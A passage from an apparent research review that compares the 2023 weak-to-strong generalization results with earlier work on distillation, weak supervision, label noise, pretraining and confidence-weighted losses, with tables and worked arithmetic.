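In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) reversed the usual direction of distillation by having small networks teach large ones. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 reached 75.9% accuracy without a teacher and 77.3% when taught by MobileNetV2, a smaller network with 68.4% accuracy. They also stopped training a ResNet18 after one epoch, when its accuracy was 15.5%, and used it to teach MobileNetV2, which improved from 68.4% to 70.7%.

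That student was 55 points more accurate than its teacher, but the comparison is almost meaningless, because the student also trained on the correct labels. Its loss was

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(q,p)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^t_\tau,p_\tau)$$

Here $H(q,p)$ measures how badly the student's predictions $p$ fit the true labels $q$, and the other term measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, $p^t$. The subscript $\tau$ marks probabilities that have been softened, meaning spread more evenly over the classes. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The meaningful gain is the student's 2.3-point improvement over its own result without a teacher.

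Yuan, Tay and colleagues explain this gain as *regularization*, a general term for measures against overfitting. They compare a bad teacher's softened output to label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% for the right class with something like 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. This discourages overconfident predictions, and the teacher's output has a similar effect.

They tested the idea with an artificial teacher that gives the correct class the highest probability and treats all the wrong classes alike. This teacher provides only the true label and some smoothing, yet it raised MobileNetV2 to 70.9%, slightly more than the one-epoch teacher did. Ordinary label smoothing raised it to only 69.3%, so the amount and form of smoothing matter. But the student's improvement evidently did not depend on anything the bad teacher had learned about images. This cannot explain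 the 2023 result, in which the weak labels were the student's only information about the answers.

### Testing the 2023 distinctions

Besides the random starting weights and the access to ground truth in the work of Furlanello and Xie, Burns and colleagues name the very weak supervision in their own work as a third difference from most earlier studies. They wanted a gap in ability comparable to a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader.

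The objection about ground truth is the strongest. It applies fully to Noisy Student, in substance to the born-again networks, and also to Yuan, Tay and colleagues, whose students always trained on correct labels. It does not apply to Dehghani and colleagues, whose student trained only on BM25's output, or to Snorkel, which needs no hand-labeled training data.

The distinction about very weak supervision is hard to apply consistently. A teacher with 15.5% accuracy is very weak, but its student also had correct labels. Xie and colleagues used strong teachers and mostly increased model size one step at a time. The widest gap in the born-again experiments was 12 points of accuracy and a factor of more than 40 in parameters, while the 2023 models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. BM25 and hand-written rules have no comparable size.

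The students in Dehghani and colleagues' work, the born-again networks and Noisy Student started from random weights, whereas those in the 2023 work were pretrained. Snorkel users choose their own student model. Pretrained models had been used in weakly supervised search before 2023, however. *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (2019) describes rankers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained without ground-truth labels. They beat BM25 by a large margin on three datasets. Their labels combined several sources, so beating BM25 alone does not prove that the rankers were better than their labels.

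The table puts the main studies next to the 2023 experiment. The entries for Snorkel describe the method and its headline results.

| Study | Student more capable than source | No ground truth for the student | Student pretrained | Source a model of the same kind | Several sizes compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No, a formula | No |
| Ratner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not required | No, rules | No |
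| Furlanello and colleagues | Equal, and stronger in one test | Only in form | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Equal or larger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yuan, Tay and colleagues | In the reversed tests | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row has a plain "yes" in every column, partly because the columns are features of the 2023 experiment. Noisy Student would look better in a table based on its own features. Among the older studies, those that withheld ground truth used a formula or rules as the source, while those that used a neural network as the source gave the student correct labels in some form.

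### What a gain over the source can show

The effect has occurred if a student scores higher than its source on ground truth and has no other information about the correct answers. Dehghani and colleagues showed this as clearly as the OpenAI team did. Their work is the closest precedent in this group for the finding that students are usually more accurate than their supervisors, but it is only a partial one because it lacks pretraining, one of the conditions set out at the start. The student was more flexible than BM25 and saw no ground truth, and BM25's errors came from its own limits, so a student could have learned them. BM25 is a formula rather than a network, but this seems less important because it doesn't make the student's success any less surprising.

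The two results also differ in how often the student outdid its source. In 2023 PGR was positive for nearly every pair of models, while in 2017 most versions of the student performed worse than their source.

Comparing the two scores doesn't show why the student won. The rankers may have averaged out BM25's accidental errors over millions of queries, or their embeddings may have matched related words that BM25 treats as unrelated. Their inability to copy the formula exactly may also have helped. The nine versions narrow down the explanation only a little: they all learned from BM25's output, but only the ones with learned embeddings and a ranking objective won.

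The 2023 result from naive finetuning leaves the same uncertainty. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" points to pretraining as the explanation. Testing this would require training the same network on the same weak labels with and without pretraining. Dehghani and colleagues made a very small comparison of this kind, pretraining only the word embeddings. The pretrained embeddings helped when training data was limited, but the advantage disappeared with more data, at about the point where the student overtook BM25. This is a direct test, but it provides little evidence about GPT-4 because embeddings are a small part of what a language model learns in pretraining.

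### Passing labels up through intermediate models

The chess experiment also raises the question of whether it helps to put models of intermediate size between a weak supervisor and a strong student. Burns and colleagues call this a long-standing idea in AI alignment. Under proposals dating back to at least 2018, people would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a more capable one.

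The chess chain described earlier had four models, so the final student was three steps away from the smallest supervisor. Naive training had given a high PGR when the gap between supervisor and student was small and a low PGR when it was large, so three small steps seemed likely to work better than one large step.

Invented numbers show how the gains could add up. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the three larger models would solve 30%, 40% and 50% if they trained on correct moves. If one big step has a PGR of 5%, the largest model ends up at 21.5%. If each small step recovers 40% of its own gap, the scores are

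$$20+0.4\,(30-20)=24$$

$$24+0.4\,(40-24)=30.4$$

$$30.4+0.4\,(50-30.4)\approx 38.2$$

The three steps together recover 61% of the original gap. This depends on PGR being much higher for small steps than for one big step. If each small step recovers 30% and the big step 50%, three steps lead to 34.7% and one step to 35%, so the extra steps gain nothing.

The 2023 results fit this reasoning. Bootstrapping raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. It helped little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling, where PGR did not fall as the gap grew.

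The chess comparison sets three rounds of training against one, so the number of rounds changes along with the model sizes. Training the largest model three times, each time on labels from its previous version, would help to separate the two effects. Older work gives some reason to think that extra rounds help on their own.

Noisy Student is the best-known example. It reached its final result in three rounds. A B7 network taught the much larger L2, and L2 then taught new copies of itself twice. Accuracy after the three rounds was 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%, though the last round also used a larger share of pseudo-labeled images in each training step. Only the first round involved a change of size, so the later gains did not come from using intermediate models. Every round included correct labels, which limits how far errors can build up, whereas in the chess chain only the smallest model trained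 on correct moves.

Furlanello and colleagues had also trained several generations of students, all of the same size. The accuracy of one sequence of DenseNets rose from 82.4% to 82.8% to 83.4%, while another sequence got slightly worse in the third generation. They describe the gains as inconsistent but positive, and found that improvement leveled off after a few generations.

*Gradual self-training*, which Kumar, Ma and Liang proposed in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), has intermediate steps of another kind. It is meant for data that drift away from the labeled examples. A model trained on photographs of streets at noon, for instance, might have to work at night. Instead of labeling night scenes straight away, it labels afternoon scenes, retrains on those labels, and then goes on to dusk and finally night. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022)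 gives each step as

$$h_t=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f(x),\,h_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous classifier, $S_t$ is the unlabeled data at step $t$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The new classifier $h_t$ is the one that best fits the previous classifier's labels.

Kumar, Ma and Liang's method resembles the chess procedure in replacing one large gap with several small ones. In their method the data change while the set of possible classifiers, $\mathcal{H}$, stays the same, whereas in the chess experiment the models grow and the task stays the same. They also define two useful baselines, self-training once on the final data and self-training on it repeatedly. A control like the repeated version would help in interpreting the chess result.

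Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019), found that a large network teaches a very small one better through a medium-sized "teacher assistant". They report that an assistant of any intermediate size improved the result, and they raise the possibility of longer chains. Distillation here goes from large models to small ones, the opposite of the direction in chess, and it faces the opposite difficulty. A very small student may be unable to represent what its teacher knows, whereas a very large one can reproduce its supervisor's answers so closely that it repeats the mistakes.

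In search research, Dehghani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a trained ranker might produce better labels than BM25, and that another model could learn from those labels. *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval*, published in April 2023, turned this into a general method in which the model trained at each step labels the data for the next. Such a chain can do without ground truth from the start, as the chess chain does from its second model onward, but the method doesn't require the models to get larger.

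All of these are partial precedents for the finding that intermediate models help. Teacher assistants are the closest precedent for using intermediate sizes, and the chain of rankers is the closest for learning from a weak source without correct labels. No precedent turned up for a chain of increasingly large models in which only the smallest was trained on correct labels, although one may well exist in the large older literature on self-training.

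## Experiments with pretrained models and imperfect labels

Burns and colleagues attribute weak-to-strong generalization mainly to pretraining, since the weak labels only have to elicit what the student has already learned. Most students in the older experiments described so far started from random weights, so if this explanation is right, those experiments lacked the main cause of the 2023 effect.

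Researchers had finetuned pretrained models on wrong labels before 2023. Some also trained the same network on the same kind of wrong labels with and without pretraining, a comparison missing from the 2023 paper.

### The same network with and without pretraining

In 2018, He and colleagues argued that pretraining only makes image networks learn faster, and that networks trained from scratch eventually catch up. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika accepted this claim for clean data but found that it does not hold when labels are wrong.

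They pretrained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then finetuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with some labels replaced at random. They did this at eleven noise levels, from no random labels to nothing but random labels. The area under the resulting error curve is close to the average test error over all the levels:

| Pretraining data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
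| None | 28.7% | 55.4% |
| ImageNet | 15.9% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet without classes related to CIFAR-10 | 14.5% | – |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | 19.3% | 49.5% |

A network cannot score zero on this measure, because even one that made no mistakes until the labels became entirely random would score about 4.5% on CIFAR-10. Pretraining alone also beat a method designed to correct label noise, which scored 25.5% on CIFAR-10 without pretraining.

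Some of the gain may come from shorter training. The pretrained networks trained for 10 epochs at a low learning rate, while those without pretraining trained for 100 and so had more time to memorize wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because a short round of finetuning is enough, which would make it partly a form of early stopping. Their pretraining also used ImageNet's category labels, whereas the 2023 language models had learned only to predict text.

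In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) ran a similar test on BERT. They finetuned it to find and classify names in text, with up to half of the training labels shuffled. BERT first learned the general patterns, then its scores hardly changed for several epochs, and then it memorized the wrong labels. During this plateau, its validation score with 30% noise was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. It also gave the correct answer for most of the mislabeled training words.

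A BERT with random starting weights had no such plateau. It fitted the noisy examples steadily from the start and did worse overall. Two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, showed the same three phases as pretrained BERT. But an image network pretrained on ImageNet began to memorize immediately, so not every kind of pretraining produces the plateau.

These comparisons directly support the idea that pretraining makes wrong labels less harmful, at least when the errors are random.

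### Labels made by rules

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested BERT on random label errors and on errors made by labeling rules. They introduced random errors into the labels of two English datasets, AG-News (news articles in four topics) and IMDb (film reviews). The rule-based errors came from Hausa and Yorùbá news headlines that simple rules had labeled by topic. One rule used the names of African countries and their capitals to identify headlines about Africa.

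| Dataset and label errors | Correct training labels | BERT, stopped early | BERT, trained to convergence | BERT trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 70% random | 30% | 85.5% | 43.8% | 94.4% |
| AG-News, 45% moved to one wrong topic per class | 55% | 88.9% | 64.7% | 94.4% |
| IMDb, 45% flipped | 55% | 80.1% | 59.0% | 94.0% |
| Yorùbá, rules | 67% | 64.7% | 63.9% | 74.5% |
| Hausa, rules | 50% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 83.6% |

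With random errors, BERT was far more accurate than its labels. On AG-News with 70% noise, PGR comes to about 86%, counting the labels as the supervisor. With rule-made labels, BERT was slightly less accurate than the labels. (This comparison is rough, because the accuracy of the labels is for the training set and BERT's is for the test set.)

Early stopping made a difference of over 40 points on the noisiest version of AG-News and none on Hausa. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on BERT's loss at the stopping point. With randomly corrupted labels, the loss was much higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, so the two were easy to tell apart. With rule-made labels, they were much harder to separate because BERT had been fitting both at similar rates. The team suggests that BERT could learn the rules' mistakes from the text. Four established methods for handling noise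 brought little or no improvement, and one lowered accuracy on Hausa to 31.7%.

The Hausa labels were especially bad, since for at least one topic the correct label was not the most common. In the Yorùbá data the correct label was the most common for every topic, and BERT still gained nothing. Both datasets are small, with 2,045 training headlines in Hausa and 1,340 in Yorùbá. The multilingual version of BERT that the team used may also have learned too little about these languages in pretraining for fine-tuning to elicit much.

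The result makes the 2023 finding more surprising, because a small language model's errors depend on the text, as a rule's errors do. The experiment gave reason to doubt that a pretrained model trained on a small model's labels would be more accurate than those labels without some correction for errors. However, in the 2024 work of Lang and colleagues, the two-word rule for film reviews did produce a student that was better than the rule on negative reviews. Pretraining evidently helps with only some systematic errors.

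### Large networks that need few labels

If labels only bring out what a model has already learned, a few should be enough, and larger models should need fewer. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found this pattern in image networks in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020).

They pretrained the networks by *contrastive learning*, which uses no labels. The method makes two distorted versions of each image, by cropping and recoloring it for example, and trains the network to give the two versions similar internal descriptions while keeping them different from those of other images. The team then finetuned the networks on 1%, 10% or all of ImageNet's labels:

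| Network | Parameters | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels | All labels, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 24 million | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Intermediate | 233 million | 70.2% | 76.6% | 81.1% | 79.1% |
| Largest | 795 million | 74.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% | 80.5% |

With 1% of the labels, fewer than 13 per class, the largest network was 17 points better than the smallest. With all the labels, its lead was about 7 points with pretraining and about 4 without. Large networks learned the most from the small set of labels, although one might have expected them to overfit it. These labels were correct, however, so the experiment tests learning from few labels rather than from incorrect ones.

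In a later step, the finetuned network acted as a teacher by labeling ImageNet's images, and a new network of the same design trained on these labels alone. With the largest network, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 76.6% when the teacher had learned from 1% of the labels, and from 80.1% to 80.9% with 10%. With the network finetuned on all the labels as the ceiling, PGR is about 21% and 27%, respectively.

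In the distillation experiments discussed earlier, the teacher had usually been trained on the correct labels for its student's training images. In the work of Chen and colleagues, the teacher had been trained on correct labels for as few as 1% of those images, so the student's gain can't have come from correct labels passed on through the teacher's output. In this respect, their work is a closer precedent for the main 2023 finding than born-again networks or Noisy Student, although the student was no larger than its teacher.

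### AlexNet as the supervisor

The 2023 image experiment combined label-free pretraining with a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet label ImageNet's validation images, used 40,000 of them for training and kept 10,000 for testing. The students were linear classifiers trained on AlexNet's labels, on top of frozen networks that Caron and colleagues had pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

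The two students described earlier were a probe on a DINO ResNet-50, with a PGR of 57.8%, and a probe on a larger vision transformer, with a PGR of 41.5%.

This result is easier to interpret than one from finetuning because the network was frozen. The weak labels could not change its features, so the probes could only recombine what DINO had already learned. The OpenAI team also trained probes on frozen language models, with other probes as supervisors, and found the same general pattern as with finetuning. Probes also satisfy the convexity assumption in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, though the theorem is about predicting numbers, not choosing among categories.

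Two earlier studies examined contrastive features with wrong labels. One, *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (2021), investigated why some methods designed for noisy labels perform worse than others. The wrong labels might be misleading the networks, or the networks might have too few correct labels to learn good features. The same methods worked "remarkably well" when they started from contrastive features, which suggests that poor features were a large part of the problem.

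In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proved a result that nearly predicts the probes' success. In contrastive features, most of the variation lies along a few directions, one for each subclass of the data, and the correct labels line up with these directions. A linear layer trained on the features can therefore learn the correct labels without overfitting the noise. In experiments with 80% random label errors, starting from such features raised the accuracy of noise-handling methods by an average of 27.18% on CIFAR-10 and 15.58% on CIFAR-100.

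Textbook linear regression shows why the number of directions matters. With $n$ examples and $d$ independent features, random label errors of variance $\sigma^2$ add about

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

to the student's squared error. With 10,000 examples and 2,000 features, the student inherits a fifth of the noise. If pretraining has packed everything relevant into 20 directions and the student uses only those, it inherits 0.2%. This small number of useful directions is sometimes called the *intrinsic dimension* of the problem. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak relied on a similar structure in their proof about early stopping.

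A supervisor's systematic errors don't average out in this way. If AlexNet confuses two similar breeds of dog, DINO's features for them are probably similar too, and the probe can reproduce the confusion. In the terms of Li and Cai's 2026 analysis, pretraining changes which of the supervisor's errors the student can represent. The student learns only the errors that fit its features, which is consistent with the probes recovering only about half of the gap.

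The work of Xue and colleagues is a close but partial precedent for the AlexNet experiment. They also trained a linear student on self-supervised features with badly wrong labels, but the errors in their main tests were random and didn't come from a weaker model.

### The objection that the models had seen the tasks before

One objection to the 2023 result is that GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained questions like those in the test datasets, along with correct answers written by people. If so, the large models had already had strong supervision on these tasks, and the weak labels only had to bring out what they had already learned. A superhuman model's pretraining data would not contain superhuman answers, so its knowledge might be much harder to bring out.

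Burns and colleagues raise this problem, which they call "pretraining leakage". They think it highly likely that the pretraining data included simple science questions similar to those in one of their datasets, and they acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic. They respond with the AlexNet experiment, in which students built on DINO, a model pretrained without category labels, still outperformed their supervisor.

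That reply shows that the effect doesn't require earlier exposure to the answers, but not how much exposure contributed on the language tasks. Across the three main settings, PGR was highest on popular public datasets and lowest on OpenAI's private preference data, which is compatible with the objection. But these settings differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the objection better in 2019 by removing 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data. Pretraining helped just as much without them, so its benefit had not come from seeing the same kinds of object. An equivalent test for language would involve removing everything that resembles a task from the pretraining text, retraining the models and measuring PGR. This would be expensive, and it would be hard to decide which texts resemble a task.

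### Signs that the knowledge was already there

The 2023 paper also includes several experiments on how easily a pretrained model's knowledge can be elicited. In the simplest, the team put five examples labeled by the weak supervisor in the model's prompt instead of finetuning it. Small students did badly, but the largest did about as well as students finetuned on the full set of weak labels, and sometimes better. Finetuning with the confidence loss usually did better than prompting. Five labels, some of them probably wrong, can hardly teach a model a task from scratch, so the largest students probably relied on what they had learned in pretraining.

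By comparison, Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed about 25 examples of a type of name before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. Finetuning and prompting are different procedures, but the contrast suggests that pretraining at BERT's scale does not make knowledge nearly as easy to bring out.

**Reading the answer from the activations.** The team also measured how well a linear probe could find the correct answer in the model's final layer:

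| Training on a subset of the language tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, ground truth | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then probe on ground truth | 78% |
| Finetuning on ground truth | 82% |

Finetuning on labels with many errors made the correct answers easier to read from the student's internal features, closing 60% of the gap between the other two results. The probe on the finetuned student also did noticeably better than the student's own answers, so some of the student's errors came from its output layer even though its internal features had improved. Because the probe needs ground truth, it can help diagnose the student but is not yet a training method.

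The closest precedent that Burns and colleagues name is work by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023), who found that a model finetuned on biased labels can still represent the intended concept well even when its answers are very biased. Izmailov also co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper. The earlier work is only a partial precedent because the bias came from misleading cues in the data rather than from a weaker model.

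Unsupervised finetuning, which is extra training on the text of the conversations, raised PGR in reward modeling by about 10 to 20 points. Combined with stopping training when performance on ground-truth labels peaked, it brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. PGR also rose when the supervisors received the same extra training, so the gain did not depend on giving it to the student alone.

The technique was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model without using any preference labels. Burns and colleagues trace it to Dai and Le (2015), and cite Radford and colleagues (2017) for the finding that a model trained to predict online reviews comes to represent their sentiment clearly. The technique was therefore eight years old by 2023, but its use to improve learning from a weaker model's labels appears to be new, so the earlier work is a partial precedent.

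Finetuning can also suppress what a model knows. Some chess students became less accurate after finetuning than they had been *zero-shot* (without any finetuning). Their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so they already had fairly good knowledge of chess, which training on weak labels could override.

Another possible cause is that the student adapts to the level of its training examples, which can evidently happen even when every label is right. In a separate test, the team finetuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

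The paper cites three studies from 2022, by Kumar, Wortsman, Awadalla and their colleagues, in which finetuning sometimes gave worse results than zero-shot prompting on data unlike the training data. These are partial precedents, since a shift in the data caused the decline. As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues had proposed training a linear probe first and then finetuning the whole network. The OpenAI team tried this on their own student models and saw no improvement over ordinary finetuning.

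### Scale and elicitation as separate claims

The claim about elicitation has the longer history. The work of Hendrycks and colleagues is a direct precedent for the idea that pretraining makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels, and Tänzer and colleagues confirmed this for language models. The contrastive studies are the closest partial precedents for the stronger claim that imperfect labels can bring out knowledge a model already has. They did not use a weaker model as supervisor, and the poor results with rule-made labels show that this difference is essential. Even in 2023, the evidence for the stronger claim was indirect, apart from the experiments with frozen networks, because all of the team's language models were pretrained.

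A newer claim is that PGR on language tasks rose with the size of the student, across models spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Chen and colleagues had shown that larger pretrained networks get more out of limited supervision, but their networks differed by a factor of 33 in parameters and their labels were correct. The BERT experiments on wrong labels did not compare models over a wide range of sizes. No earlier study turned up in which larger pretrained models recovered more of the gap when learning from the same weaker model. The claim holds only for the language tasks, since in chess PGR fell as student size increased. The objection about prior exposure also applies fully to this claim, because larger models are likely to remember more of what they have read.

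## Comparisons of losses that trust the student's own predictions

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues changes the weak labels by mixing in the student's own current answers, whereas better pretraining and better stopping points leave the labels unchanged. The loss produced the largest improvement in the 2023 paper, although most of its components had been published years earlier.

### How the loss works

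For a yes-or-no question, let $w$ be the weak label, $f$ the probability that the student gives to "yes", and $h$ the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, measures how badly $f$ fits a target $q$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f,q)=-q\log f-(1-q)\log(1-f)$$

The confidence loss adds two of these, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,h)$$

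With $\alpha=0$ this is naive finetuning. Cross-entropy is linear in $q$ and the two weights add up to 1, so averaging the losses comes to the same thing as averaging the targets:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f,\ (1-\alpha)w+\alpha h\big)$$

The student therefore trains with the ordinary loss on an edited label. Suppose the weak label is 0.7, the student's probability is 0.4, which rounds to 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The edited label is

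$$0.25\times 0.7+0.75\times 0=0.175$$

Naive finetuning would raise the student's probability of "yes" from 0.4 toward 0.7, but the confidence loss lowers it toward 0.175. If the correct answer is "no", the student avoids learning a mistake.

If the correct answer is "yes", the same arithmetic does harm. The supervisor was right and the student was mildly wrong, and training makes the student more firmly wrong. A more certain weak label would not help, because even a label of 1 gives a target of only 0.25. Whenever $\alpha$ is above one half, the target falls on the same side of one half as the student's rounded answer, so the weak label for an example cannot reverse the student's answer on that example. The student can still change its answer through what it learns from other examples.

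The loss should therefore help when the student is usually right where it disagrees with its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the student is right in most disagreements only if it is already more accurate than its supervisor. This means the loss can only increase an accuracy advantage that the student already has.

Burns and colleagues made two additions that reduce the risk. First, they started $\alpha$ at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In the example above, the target drops below the student's 0.4 once $\alpha$ passes 0.43, about 11% of the way through training. Until then the student moves toward the weak label, so it has some time to learn what the task is before its own answers count for much.

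The second addition is an adaptive rounding threshold. A student can make its answers agree perfectly with their rounded versions by saying "yes" to everything with complete certainty. To prevent this, the team set the threshold separately for each batch of training examples, so that exactly half the answers round to "yes". If a student's probabilities on four examples are 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would round them all to "yes", while the adaptive threshold rounds the lower two to "no".

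Even with a perfect student, this rule would round about two answers the wrong way in each batch of 32, because only about one in seven random batches from evenly balanced data contains exactly 16 examples of each class. The rule also requires knowing that the classes are balanced, which the team had arranged when preparing the datasets. They note that unbalanced classes would require estimating the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions, and that the approach is practical only for tasks with few classes. The rule made little or no difference for most datasets and pairs of models, though it improved the results significantly in a few settings.

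### The gain on language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, this would raise the student's accuracy from about 65% to nearly 76%. On many datasets, students recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. It also brought little benefit, or did harm, on datasets where larger models scored lower even when trained on ground truth. One would expect this difference between large and small students if the loss mainly widens an existing lead. But the largest students also had a higher $\alpha$, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of student size.

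Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less, mostly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched ground truth more often than it matched the weak supervisor. The loss also made results depend less on when training stopped, though it did little when the prompt stated the weak label.

The team tried simpler ways to reward confidence, such as a penalty on probabilities near 0.5. These helped in preliminary tests with linear probes but generally performed worse than the main loss in finetuning. They failed when the classes were very unbalanced or when the team left out the balancing rule.

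Another version multiplied the two models' probabilities instead of averaging targets. In the earlier example, "yes" gets $0.7\times0.4=0.28$ and "no" gets $0.3\times0.6=0.18$, so the normalized target for "yes" is about 0.61. A confident supervisor can outweigh a less confident student. This version consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main loss.

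### Entropy and pseudo-labels

The oldest of the direct ancestors comes from research on learning with few labels. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, used unlabeled examples to improve a classifier by rewarding confident predictions on them. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$H(f)=-f\log f-(1-f)\log(1-f)$$

Entropy is highest at $f=0.5$ and zero when the model is certain. Penalizing it moves the boundary between classes away from regions with many examples, which makes sense if each class forms its own cluster. Grandvalet and Bengio report that giving the unlabeled data an adjustable weight made the method robust when this assumption failed. The weight $\alpha$ in the 2023 loss has a similar purpose.

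The two methods differ mainly in the rounding. EleutherAI's replication shows that using $f$ in place of $h$ turns the second term of the confidence loss into $\alpha H(f)$, an entropy penalty. Rounding makes this term much stronger when the student is unsure. A model computes its probability from an internal score, and with a fixed target, gradient descent moves that score in proportion to the target minus the probability. In the running example, the weak label pulls the score up by $0.25\times(0.7-0.4)=0.075$. The rounded answer pulls it down by 0.30, but an entropy penalty with the same weight would pull it down by only 0.073. If the entropy penalty replaced the rounded answer, the two pulls would nearly cancel and the student would stay at about 0.4.

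In 2013, Lee applied the same idea to deep networks, using the networks' own predictions on unlabeled examples as training targets, called *pseudo-labels*. The method improved results on MNIST when few labels were available. Lee's pseudo-labels correspond to $h$ in the 2023 loss.

Both methods are for data in which some examples have reliable labels and the rest have none. In the 2023 experiment, every training example has a label, and any label may be wrong. Research on noisy labels had already dealt with this problem using nearly the same formula.

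### Bootstrapping from noisy labels

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, mixed each given label with the network's current prediction. (Their "bootstrapping" takes place within one model, unlike the chain of chess models that Burns and colleagues gave the same name.) Written as losses to minimize, their two versions are

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_k\big[\beta t_k+(1-\beta)q_k\big]\log q_k$$

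$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\sum_k\big[\beta t_k+(1-\beta)z_k\big]\log q_k$$

where $t_k$ is the given label for class $k$, $q_k$ is the network's probability for that class, and $z_k$ is 1 for the network's top class and 0 for the others. Since $\beta$ is the weight on the given label, it corresponds to $1-\alpha$. The hard version with two classes is the 2023 loss without its two additions.

Reed and colleagues found that $\beta=0.95$ worked best for the soft version and 0.8 for the hard one. They also point out that the soft version is equivalent to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy penalty. The equivalence holds only if training accounts for the target changing with the prediction. If each update treats the target as fixed, the network's own contribution to the target cancels out and the update is 95% of the ordinary one.

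The hard version usually did better, but the size of the gain varied a great deal:

| Task | Ordinary loss | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emotions in faces, accuracy | 85.3% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Finding people in photographs, average precision | 30.9% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

The large gain in the second row comes from a task in which annotators had marked only some of the people. The ordinary loss penalized the network for finding the others, but the network's own predictions could fill in the missing labels. On a broader test with 200 kinds of object, the best combination raised mean average precision only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

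Reed and colleagues warned that too much skepticism toward the labels could produce a "delusional agent", so they gave the labels most of the weight. With $\beta=0.8$, if the label is "yes" and the network predicts "no", the target for "yes" is 0.8. The 2023 loss uses the same formula, but with $\alpha=0.75$ it gives most of the weight to the student's prediction, and the target would be 0.25. Favoring the student makes sense only if it has already learned a good deal, as a large pretrained model has.

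### A weight for every example

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, objected to giving the model's own predictions the same weight for every example, because a small fixed weight corrects wrong labels too little and also alters correct ones. They instead estimated a separate weight for each example from its loss.

Because networks fit wrong labels later than correct ones, mislabeled examples tend to have higher losses early in training. After each epoch, Arazo and colleagues fitted two overlapping curves to the distribution of losses, one for clean examples and one for mislabeled ones. They used the estimated probability that an example was mislabeled as the weight on the network's own prediction in the training target. An example that is 90% likely to be mislabeled gets a target made up mostly of the network's prediction, while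 one that is probably clean keeps its label almost unchanged.

They compared this with Reed and colleagues' fixed weights on CIFAR-10, at the end of training:

| Loss | 20% of labels randomized | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 55.9% | 25.3% |
| Fixed weight, soft | 81.7% | 55.9% | 24.8% |
| Fixed weight, hard | 81.4% | 56.4% | 25.7% |
| Weight for each example, soft | 83.3% | 57.0% | 27.8% |
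| Weight for each example, hard | 83.4% | 65.0% | 64.2% |

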